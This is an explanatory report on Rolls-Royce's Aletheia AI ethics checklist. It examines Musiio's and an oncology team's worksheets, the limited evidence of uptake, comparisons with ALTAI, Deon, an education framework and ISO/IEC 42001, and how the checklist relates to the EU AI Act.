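Musiio's AI labels recordings with features such as key and tempo so companies can search large catalogues. The Musiio sheet has the standard 32 items with Musiio's answers beside them, although TechInformed reported that Rolls-Royce had published a further framework for music.

The Musiio team recalled in its published worksheet that Hazel Savage, the company's co-founder and chief executive, had once tagged 2,000 songs by hand, which took two weeks and was "mind numbingly boring". At that rate, one person would need about 38 years to tag 2 million tracks, which the AI can do in a day.

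Musiio gave figures for accuracy as well as speed under item 14, and put the AI's accuracy at around 90 per cent. A person tagging one track can be 100 per cent accurate, but the company had seen this drop to 50–75 per cent when people tagged thousands. This is a better answer than the borescope team's because it shows where the AI does better than people and where it does worse. But Musiio did not say how many people it had tested, on which tags, or who decided the right answers. Deciding is fairly straightforward for tempo, but the "right" answer for a tag such as mood is another person's opinion.

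If the 90 per cent refers to whole tracks, a day's output of 2 million would include about 200,000 mistakes. That error rate would be intolerable in engine inspection, but in music tagging a mistake usually means that a song turns up in the wrong search. Musiio also shows customers a percentage score for accuracy so that they can override the AI.

The team met item 18 more directly than Rolls-Royce's own engineers did. They continuously check samples of customer deliveries by hand, often on music the model has not processed before. Samples can be fairly small when errors are this common. A random sample of 400 tracks would give the error rate to within about three percentage points. The team also answered item 30 properly, naming Savage and the other co-founder, Aron Pettersson, as ultimately accountable.

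Under item 11, the company wrote that only the two founders could see its source code and models, because these were the core value of the business. The framework allows them to withhold the code, but item 11 requires an assessment of bias. On that point the team wrote only that its classifiers' behaviour was "well understood". It dealt with bias under item 15, arguing that the AI has no access to visual cues and so avoids the industry's habit of judging artists by their looks. This is true, but the team also noted that successful artists are more often male, and a model can pick up that imbalance from the recordings.

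Some of the answers rest on a misreading of the item:

- Item 27 concerns government controls on exports. Musiio explained how customers download their data.
- Item 32 concerns the risks of adapting one AI system's knowledge for another. Musiio described moving data within a data centre.
- Item 7 concerns whether suppliers can stay in business. Musiio replied that using a cloud provider is less wasteful than building its own data centre.

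These mistakes probably did little harm in a music company. But they show that one-line items written by aerospace engineers can confuse people in another industry, and that a team can fill in the whole evidence column without considering every risk. Rolls-Royce published the sheet as a case study without correcting the mistakes.

#### When the evidence is a reason for not doing something

Item 28 requires an IT security expert to approve the protections for confidential information. Musiio wrote that it had raised only 1.2 million Singapore dollars and could not afford an outside security officer to review its product. Pettersson, also the chief technology officer, would manage security "to the best of our ability" while the company was under five years old and until it reached a Series B funding round, a later and usually larger stage of investment. Rolls-Royce cites this in its FAQ as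 an acceptable use of the framework, saying that a start-up can address such steps later.

In one respect this is the most useful entry on either sheet, because a record label can learn about a specific weakness from it and act on it, for example by keeping unreleased songs off the service or paying for its own review. The borescope team answered the same item by saying that confidential information goes through "the corporate information assurance process", which sounds more reassuring, but an outsider learns less from it.

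This entry is evidence that Musiio was honest about its security, but not that the security was good. Warren East promised that organisations which follow the framework "can be sure" their project is trustworthy, but that promise cannot apply to an item the organisation has openly put off.

Somebody also needs to follow up the exception. Musiio started in 2018, so its five years ended in 2023, but the worksheet has no space to record whether a review happened then. It would help to add a deadline for each exception and the name of the person who accepts the risk until then. At Musiio, that person would probably have been one of the founders, who were also responsible for the security and the algorithms. A small company may have no alternative, but this would mean that nobody independent agreed to the delay.

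### The cancer care template

The oncology sheet began with Matthew Katz, a radiation oncologist in Massachusetts. According to Rolls-Royce's *How industrial AI can support AI in oncology*, Katz heard a BBC radio piece about AI ethics in December 2020 and contacted the company. The Manchester Cancer Research Centre's *The ALETHEIA framework in radiation oncology* traces the collaboration to an exchange on Twitter. It also describes how Marianne Aznar, a radiotherapy physicist at the University of Manchester, worked with Rolls-Royce on the adapted version.

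The cancer care worksheet leaves the evidence column of the Rolls-Royce template blank, so it shows what these specialists thought a hospital should consider but not how any AI tool performed. Some rows contain misspellings and what look like drafting notes, so it may have been a working draft.

Patients and hospital departments replace the supply chain in items 6 and 7. A hospital would assess whether the AI could harm the department, referring physicians, community care or the patient, and discuss any harm with them. Item 2 now calls for better outcomes for patients and professionals as well as better cost outcomes. It omits the words "or instead of", so a business case alone is no longer enough.

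Two additions come from clinical work. Item 8 has a note about avoiding alert fatigue, which sets in when staff receive so many warnings that they start to ignore them. Under item 9, the AI "must improve the therapeutic relationship", the bond of trust between patient and clinician. This is more demanding than most of the 32 items because it requires a result rather than an analysis. It is also hard to apply to software that patients never see, such as a tool that outlines organs on a scan. Aznar hoped that such tools would give staff more time with patients, and a hospital could at least measure whether that happened.

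The adaptation also drops some things that matter in medicine. Item 3 in the general version covers the AI's effects on human behaviour, but the oncology version requires only that users state where in the process the AI is used. Yet Aznar named automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer that usually performs well, as a lesson from aerospace. Item 12 requires the provenance of training data but omits the words about quality and representativeness that Rolls-Royce added in 2021, although Aznar warned that most models come from very specific populations at huge academic hospitals. Item 15 partly covers representativeness by requiring openness about how well nomograms (charts that predict a patient's outcome) apply to other patients.

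Item 21, on gaps in the training data, is blank, which is probably the most serious omission. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) warns that software for outlining organs and tumours can fail on anatomy absent from its training data, such as a head and neck after extensive surgical reconstruction. A hospital would want to know about such gaps before using the tool on those patients. The template also marks item 27, on export control, as not applicable. That is reasonable for most hospitals, although the general framework leaves each project to give its own reason.

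Item 18 has the stricter 2020 wording, without "a proportion of", perhaps by accident. Following it would take a lot of time. Aznar said reviewing the AI's work took almost as long as doing the job from scratch. If so, a full check would cancel most of the time saved. The tools have since improved. Zhu and colleagues report that commercial products now routinely reduce the work of outlining, although clinicians still need to review the results carefully and often edit them.

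### Uptake and evidence of effect

The clearest figure on uptake is Gorski's count of nearly 2,000 downloads in roughly the first year. This shows early interest, but not how many sheets were completed, and Rolls-Royce has not published that number.

The *Aletheia Framework* page in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools adds little. The framework's developer wrote the description, including a claim that unnamed AI developers found the framework had "aided their innovation". The page lists no use cases, and the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue. *Rolls Royce Aletheia Governance Framework* (Thomas, 2024), a guidance entry on a knowledge-sharing site, also describes the framework briefly.

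The oncology work led to a three-page article in *Clinical Oncology*, *Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy*. Hallows, Glazier and colleagues (2022) argued that ethics frameworks could help oncologists get the most benefit from AI for the least harm. Two of the five authors, including Glazier, worked for Rolls-Royce. The abstract supports adopting such frameworks but does not mention a trial of the Aletheia Framework.

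The article does not seem to have had much influence on the field. *Black box no more* (Stogiannos, Malik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 sources on AI governance for medical imaging and radiotherapy in the UK. They included neither the framework nor the article, although the article had come out eight months before the review's last search. Zhu and colleagues looked for lessons for radiotherapy in other industries, and their table of examples includes Amazon, Waymo and Volkswagen but not Rolls-Royce. This is weak evidence, because reviews leave out plenty of good work, but it is consistent with the empty list of use cases.

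As of December 2026, searches of the research literature, the news and the wider web turn up no independent evaluation of the framework and only one recent third-party use. This is *Operationalizing Aletheia v2.0 at Runtime* (2025), a white paper by the software company OrchIntel Systems about automating the checklist with its own product. The paper describes the framework as 12 "facets" but elsewhere refers to 32 checks, and one of the facets, on people's ability to contest decisions, is not among Rolls-Royce's items. OrchIntel reports 99.2 per cent agreement with manual assessments, but also a false positive rate of 5.1 per cent and a false negative rate of 2.8 per cent. If all three figures describe the same comparison, agreement could not exceed 97.2 per cent. The paper is therefore poor evidence about OrchIntel's product, and it does not show whether Rolls-Royce's worksheet improves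 AI systems.

This lack of testing is common. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined more than 220 tools for responsible AI and found that only 36.3 per cent came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. Even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence, so the borescope and Musiio sheets might well have qualified. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that people may misuse untested tools and gain false assurance from them. Musiio's answer on export control is a small example of such misuse, and a trial with a few companies outside aerospace would probably have exposed the problem.

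## How the checklist compares with other AI ethics checklists

Aletheia has several competitors, and at least two are older. This section compares it with a list from the European Commission's expert group, a short checklist for programmers, a framework for schools based on Aletheia's structure, and an international standard.

### The four alternatives

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, is the closest to Aletheia in purpose. It comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose ethics guidelines Rolls-Royce used as a source. The group published the list on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, according to Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020). The list has a section of questions for each of the guidelines' seven requirements, which range from human oversight to environmental well-being.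 In *How to complete ALTAI*, the group recommends that developers, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and future users answer the questions together on a website. The team rates its own system and receives a chart and recommendations that nobody else can see.

Deon is a much shorter checklist than Aletheia. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* describes it as a command-line tool that writes 21 questions into a file in the project's folder. Teams can delete questions or write their own. Anyone who proposes a new default question must cite a published case in which neglecting the issue led to real harm, so each question comes with examples. The Aletheia booklet has no such examples, and a few might have helped Musiio's team with the items it misread.

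*The Ethical Framework for AI in Education*, published by the Institute for Ethical AI in Education in March 2021, is meant for schools and colleges. According to an annex to the institute's final report, quoted in the OECD catalogue entry, Aletheia influenced the framework's structure. Each row runs from an objective to a criterion to a checklist question, much as Aletheia's rows run from an ethic to an item to evidence. The content is mostly new, and 13 of the 33 criteria depend on information or assurances from the supplier. A supplier could use a completed Aletheia sheet to answer the criterion on biased training data, but not those on coercing learners or encouraging addiction. The institute has since closed, as planned.

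The standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. It covers how a whole organisation manages AI, whereas an Aletheia sheet covers one project. Konfirmity's *ISO 42001 controls*, a vendor's guide, counts 38 controls (measures that reduce or maintain a risk) under nine objectives. An organisation chooses controls based on its risk assessment and justifies each inclusion or exclusion in a "statement of applicability".

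| | Aletheia | ALTAI | Deon | Education framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One A3 page | Seven web sections | A short text file | About five pages | 51 pages |
| Intended user | Developers, deployers, risk and ethics staff | A mixed team that builds, buys or uses AI | Data scientists | People who choose AI for schools and colleges | Any organisation that provides or uses AI |
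| Questions or requirements | 32 items | Questions under seven requirements | 21 questions | 33 criteria | Mandatory clauses and 38 optional controls |
| Evidence demanded | An explanation, document or link for each item, or a reason for leaving it out | Answers and a self-rating | None, though DrivenData expects teams to record discussions | The buyer's answers and the supplier's information | Documented risk process and statement of applicability |
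| Who signs off | A reviewer in the organisation | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | The buyer, in effect | Designated management |
| Checks after deployment | Five output checks | Questions about monitoring accuracy, bias and adherence | A monitoring plan and a way to withdraw the model | Evaluation of impact and periodic supplier reviews | Monitoring, internal audit and management review |
| Scrutiny of the algorithm | Provenance and bias, but not internal workings | Bias in design, traceability, explanation | Proxies for unfair variables, error rates by group, explanation | Supplier's account of its assumptions and trade-offs | Controls over the AI life cycle, as risk requires |
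| Legal or certifying force | None | None | None | None, but buyers can refuse a product | Voluntary, with certification available |

Aletheia compares well with the other free checklists on evidence and sign-off. *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics assurance, criticises ALTAI because most of its questions need only a yes or no. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, updated in February 2026, also has yes/no questions. A team can tick "yes" without much thought, but to fill in Aletheia's blank evidence box it has to write something a reviewer can challenge. However, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes criticism that ALTAI has no assessment criterion and leaves companies to judge themselves, and both points also apply to Aletheia.

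ISO/IEC 42001 partly fixes this. It requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, though it does not set a universal pass mark. Designated management must then approve any remaining risk. If the organisation seeks certification, an outside auditor can also question a decision such as Musiio's to postpone its security review. The standard also requires much more paperwork, which Glazier wanted to avoid.

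### Bias in training data under Aletheia and ALTAI

If a company builds a tool to sift CVs, the team must state under Aletheia where the training data came from (item 12) and how it made sure the data contain no unintentional or unethical bias (item 15). The team might write that the data cover five years of applications, that men and women are well represented, and that it removed names. A reviewer could then look at the data.

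ALTAI has five main questions and ten sub-questions on avoiding unfair bias. Some overlap with items in the Aletheia Framework, such as whether the data are representative. ALTAI's questions also cover tests on specific groups, a way for people to report bias, the definition of fairness, and whether the team consulted the affected communities about that definition.

Whether a tool counts as fair can depend on the definition of fairness. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified. A perfect tool selects those 160 people and makes no errors for either group, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But it selects 50 per cent of the men and only 30 per cent of the women, so it is unfair if fairness means equal selection rates. A team could complete item 15 without noticing that it had to choose between these definitions. A team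 using ALTAI would at least come across the question, though it could answer without recording its reasons. It would be best to put ALTAI's questions beside Aletheia's evidence column.

Aletheia is a better guide than ALTAI for AI used on engine parts. ALTAI's bias questions are about people, so the borescope team would have had little to say about most of them. Aletheia's items apply equally well to people and cracks, and the note in item 15 explains why a training set may need extra examples of defects.

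ALTAI has also been tried in a safety-critical setting. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a real prototype that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians, with a supplier invented for the exercise. Most of the questions were applicable, but some assumed that people interact directly with the AI, which drivers do not do with a braking subsystem. A supplier also could not answer the broadest questions about society on its own. The paper recommended versions for different industries and stages of development, and fewer repeated questions. ALTAI's length is a problem. By the paper's numbering, the first two of its seven requirements contain 32 main questions, as many as Aletheia has items.

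One planned version of the prototype has no network connection, so engineers could not routinely review its decisions on the road. A team using Aletheia would therefore struggle to carry out the independent check in item 18. The prototype also has a "safety cage" that rejects camera images unlike those in the training data and hands control back to the driver. None of Aletheia's five output checks screens inputs this way, although doing so would help with the unfamiliar conditions that a known-answer test misses.

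### What Aletheia has that the others lack

Aletheia's coverage of worker consultation and loss of skills overlaps with that of other checklists. ALTAI includes questions about informing and consulting workers and their representatives in advance, the risk of de-skilling, and retraining. Deon has only a general question about engaging stakeholders. The education framework covers staff training and the risk that AI could undermine teachers. Aletheia adds redeployment (items 4 and 5) and a company's own need to preserve a skill (item 9).

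Aletheia's treatment of suppliers is more unusual. The education framework treats suppliers as a source of information and possible harm, and ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on relationships with third parties. Only Aletheia has items on whether the AI could put a supplier out of business and on warning that supplier early. It is also the only one of the five with a specific export control requirement.

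The five output checks (items 16 to 20) are Aletheia's most useful addition. ALTAI includes a question about whether the team has taken steps to monitor accuracy, but doesn't specify them. Deon is more specific, as its current version suggests auditing sample predictions and testing for drift. Neither specifies a continuous test on known answers, a count of completed assessments or a check on data transmission. An engineer could start to design a monitoring system from Aletheia's five checks, but would find that difficult with the other lists.

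### What the 32 items omit

No item in the Aletheia Framework gives people a way to contest a decision. Item 25 comes nearest, since it lets an organisation correct or delete an individual's data, but this would not help a rejected applicant whose data are accurate. Item 30 identifies an accountable owner but doesn't require that owner to hear complaints. ALTAI includes a question about "redress by design", and Deon includes one about what the organisation will do if the results harm users.

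The checklist also doesn't require explanations for users. Items 11 to 14 come under an ethic that calls for transparency of "design, inputs and outputs", but a team could satisfy all four and still be unable to explain a result to the person it affects. This gap is consistent with Rolls-Royce's decision not to examine how the algorithm works. It matters much more to somebody who has been refused a job than to an airline that can inspect the part.

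Energy use is the third omission. "Sustainability" appears in the ethic for human impact and in items 6 and 7, but those items concern suppliers and customers. None of the 32 items mentions carbon emissions, although the OECD catalogue tags the framework with "carbon emissions". ALTAI covers the AI system's own energy use and emissions, but Deon and the education framework have no question about them, so Aletheia is not unusual in leaving them out.

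A more practical gap is that no item requires a way to switch the system off or return to an earlier version, which Deon covers in one line. A team needs to be able to withdraw the model while it investigates a failed output check. A good risk analysis under item 10 might lead a team to plan for this, but that item emphasises hazards to human safety. Aletheia also omits the handling of results in which the system has low confidence, while ALTAI includes a question on it.

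### Whether Aletheia was the first practical framework

Rolls-Royce claims in its FAQ that in December 2020 "no other frameworks went as far as we needed" in practical application. The praise from outside reviewers is known only from the company's account, because their comparisons of the checklist with their own organisations' versions are not public.

ALTAI had already been available for five months. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *European Commission publishes final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, the Commission described it as the first instrument to translate AI principles into an accessible and dynamic checklist. That claim is doubtful too, because Deon's creators were discussing their tool by October 2018, in the Podcast.__init__ episode *Of Checklists, Ethics, and Data with Emily Miller and Peter Bull*.

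Rolls-Royce announced Aletheia less than seven weeks after the final ALTAI came out, so it can reasonably say that it had finished most of its work before then. But as Inside Global Tech points out, the April 2019 guidelines already included an earlier version of ALTAI's practical question list, and those guidelines were among the documents Rolls-Royce's assurance experts were working from.

The narrower claim, that nothing went as far as Rolls-Royce needed, is believable. The company wanted a short procedure for industrial AI with specific checks during operation, and neither ALTAI nor Deon provided one. A company that wanted to protect job applicants or give users explanations would have found ALTAI more practical, even though it is longer.

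The education framework is probably the best outside evidence that Aletheia is useful. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, who chaired the institute, had commented on the original Aletheia, and said in Rolls-Royce's 2021 press release that "we adapted The Aletheia Framework for our needs". So at least one reviewer liked the format enough to reuse it, though he kept little of the content.

### Whether checklists change practice

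Early research was cautious about what a checklist can do by itself. Madaio and colleagues (2020), who worked with practitioners to design an AI fairness checklist, suggested that its greatest benefit may be to "prompt discussion and reflection that might otherwise not take place" (quoted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary). They wanted that discussion to include the people who use the technology and those it affects. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they largely treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and neglected organisational politics. Aletheia does better in one respect, because items 4, 5 and 8 involve human resources staff and employees.

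*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad review, covers 161 studies of practitioners. It found that companies have increasingly adopted toolkits and guidelines, but practitioners still often lack training and organisational support, and few tools fit their particular product or industry. Musiio's misreadings are consistent with that last finding, which also supports the cancer specialists' decision to adapt the sheet.

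Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, while 106 used interviews. Interviews can show whether people value a checklist or find it confusing, but not whether it makes their systems safer. To test that, researchers could give similar projects to teams with and without a checklist and count the faults each team misses. Until somebody does this, there isn't enough evidence to claim that Aletheia improves AI systems or that it is useless.

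Deng and colleagues also want researchers to build and evaluate tools as part of an organisation's everyday work. Rolls-Royce seems to have done this internally, but a company that downloads the checklist doesn't get the assurance process around it and has to create its own.

### What the EU AI Act would still require

The EU AI Act of 2024 turns many of these voluntary questions into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. CV-sifting tools are normally high-risk, and so is much medical software, but music tagging is not. Under the original timetable, these duties apply from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company using a recruitment tool in December 2026 therefore needs to confirm which timetable is in force,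 because the duties would apply only under the original one.

A completed Aletheia sheet would give the developer of a recruitment tool a useful start on complying with the Act. Items 12, 15 and 21 cover much of what the Act requires on training data, and the output checks could form part of the monitoring it requires after sale. Item 10 is too narrow, because the Act requires risk management to cover fundamental rights such as non-discrimination as well as health and safety. Item 13 covers who makes the decisions, but the Act also requires a design that lets people override or stop the system.

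Several duties would remain entirely unmet:

- The system must automatically record events, so that people can trace what it did.
- The developer must write full technical documentation, and instructions for the employer that uses the tool.
- Before sale, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.
- The developer must report serious incidents to the authorities.
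- The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system, and explain the AI's role in a significant decision if an applicant requests it.

Developers of recruitment tools usually carry out the conformity assessment themselves, as with Aletheia's self-assessment, but they are legally responsible for the result. They can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

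The checklist helps more with the EU AI Act's workplace rules. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and a company that had followed items 4 and 8 would already have held those discussions. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI in aircraft and their engines, which the EU regulates through aviation law. Rolls-Royce therefore has more reason to watch EASA's rules than the Act for its core business.
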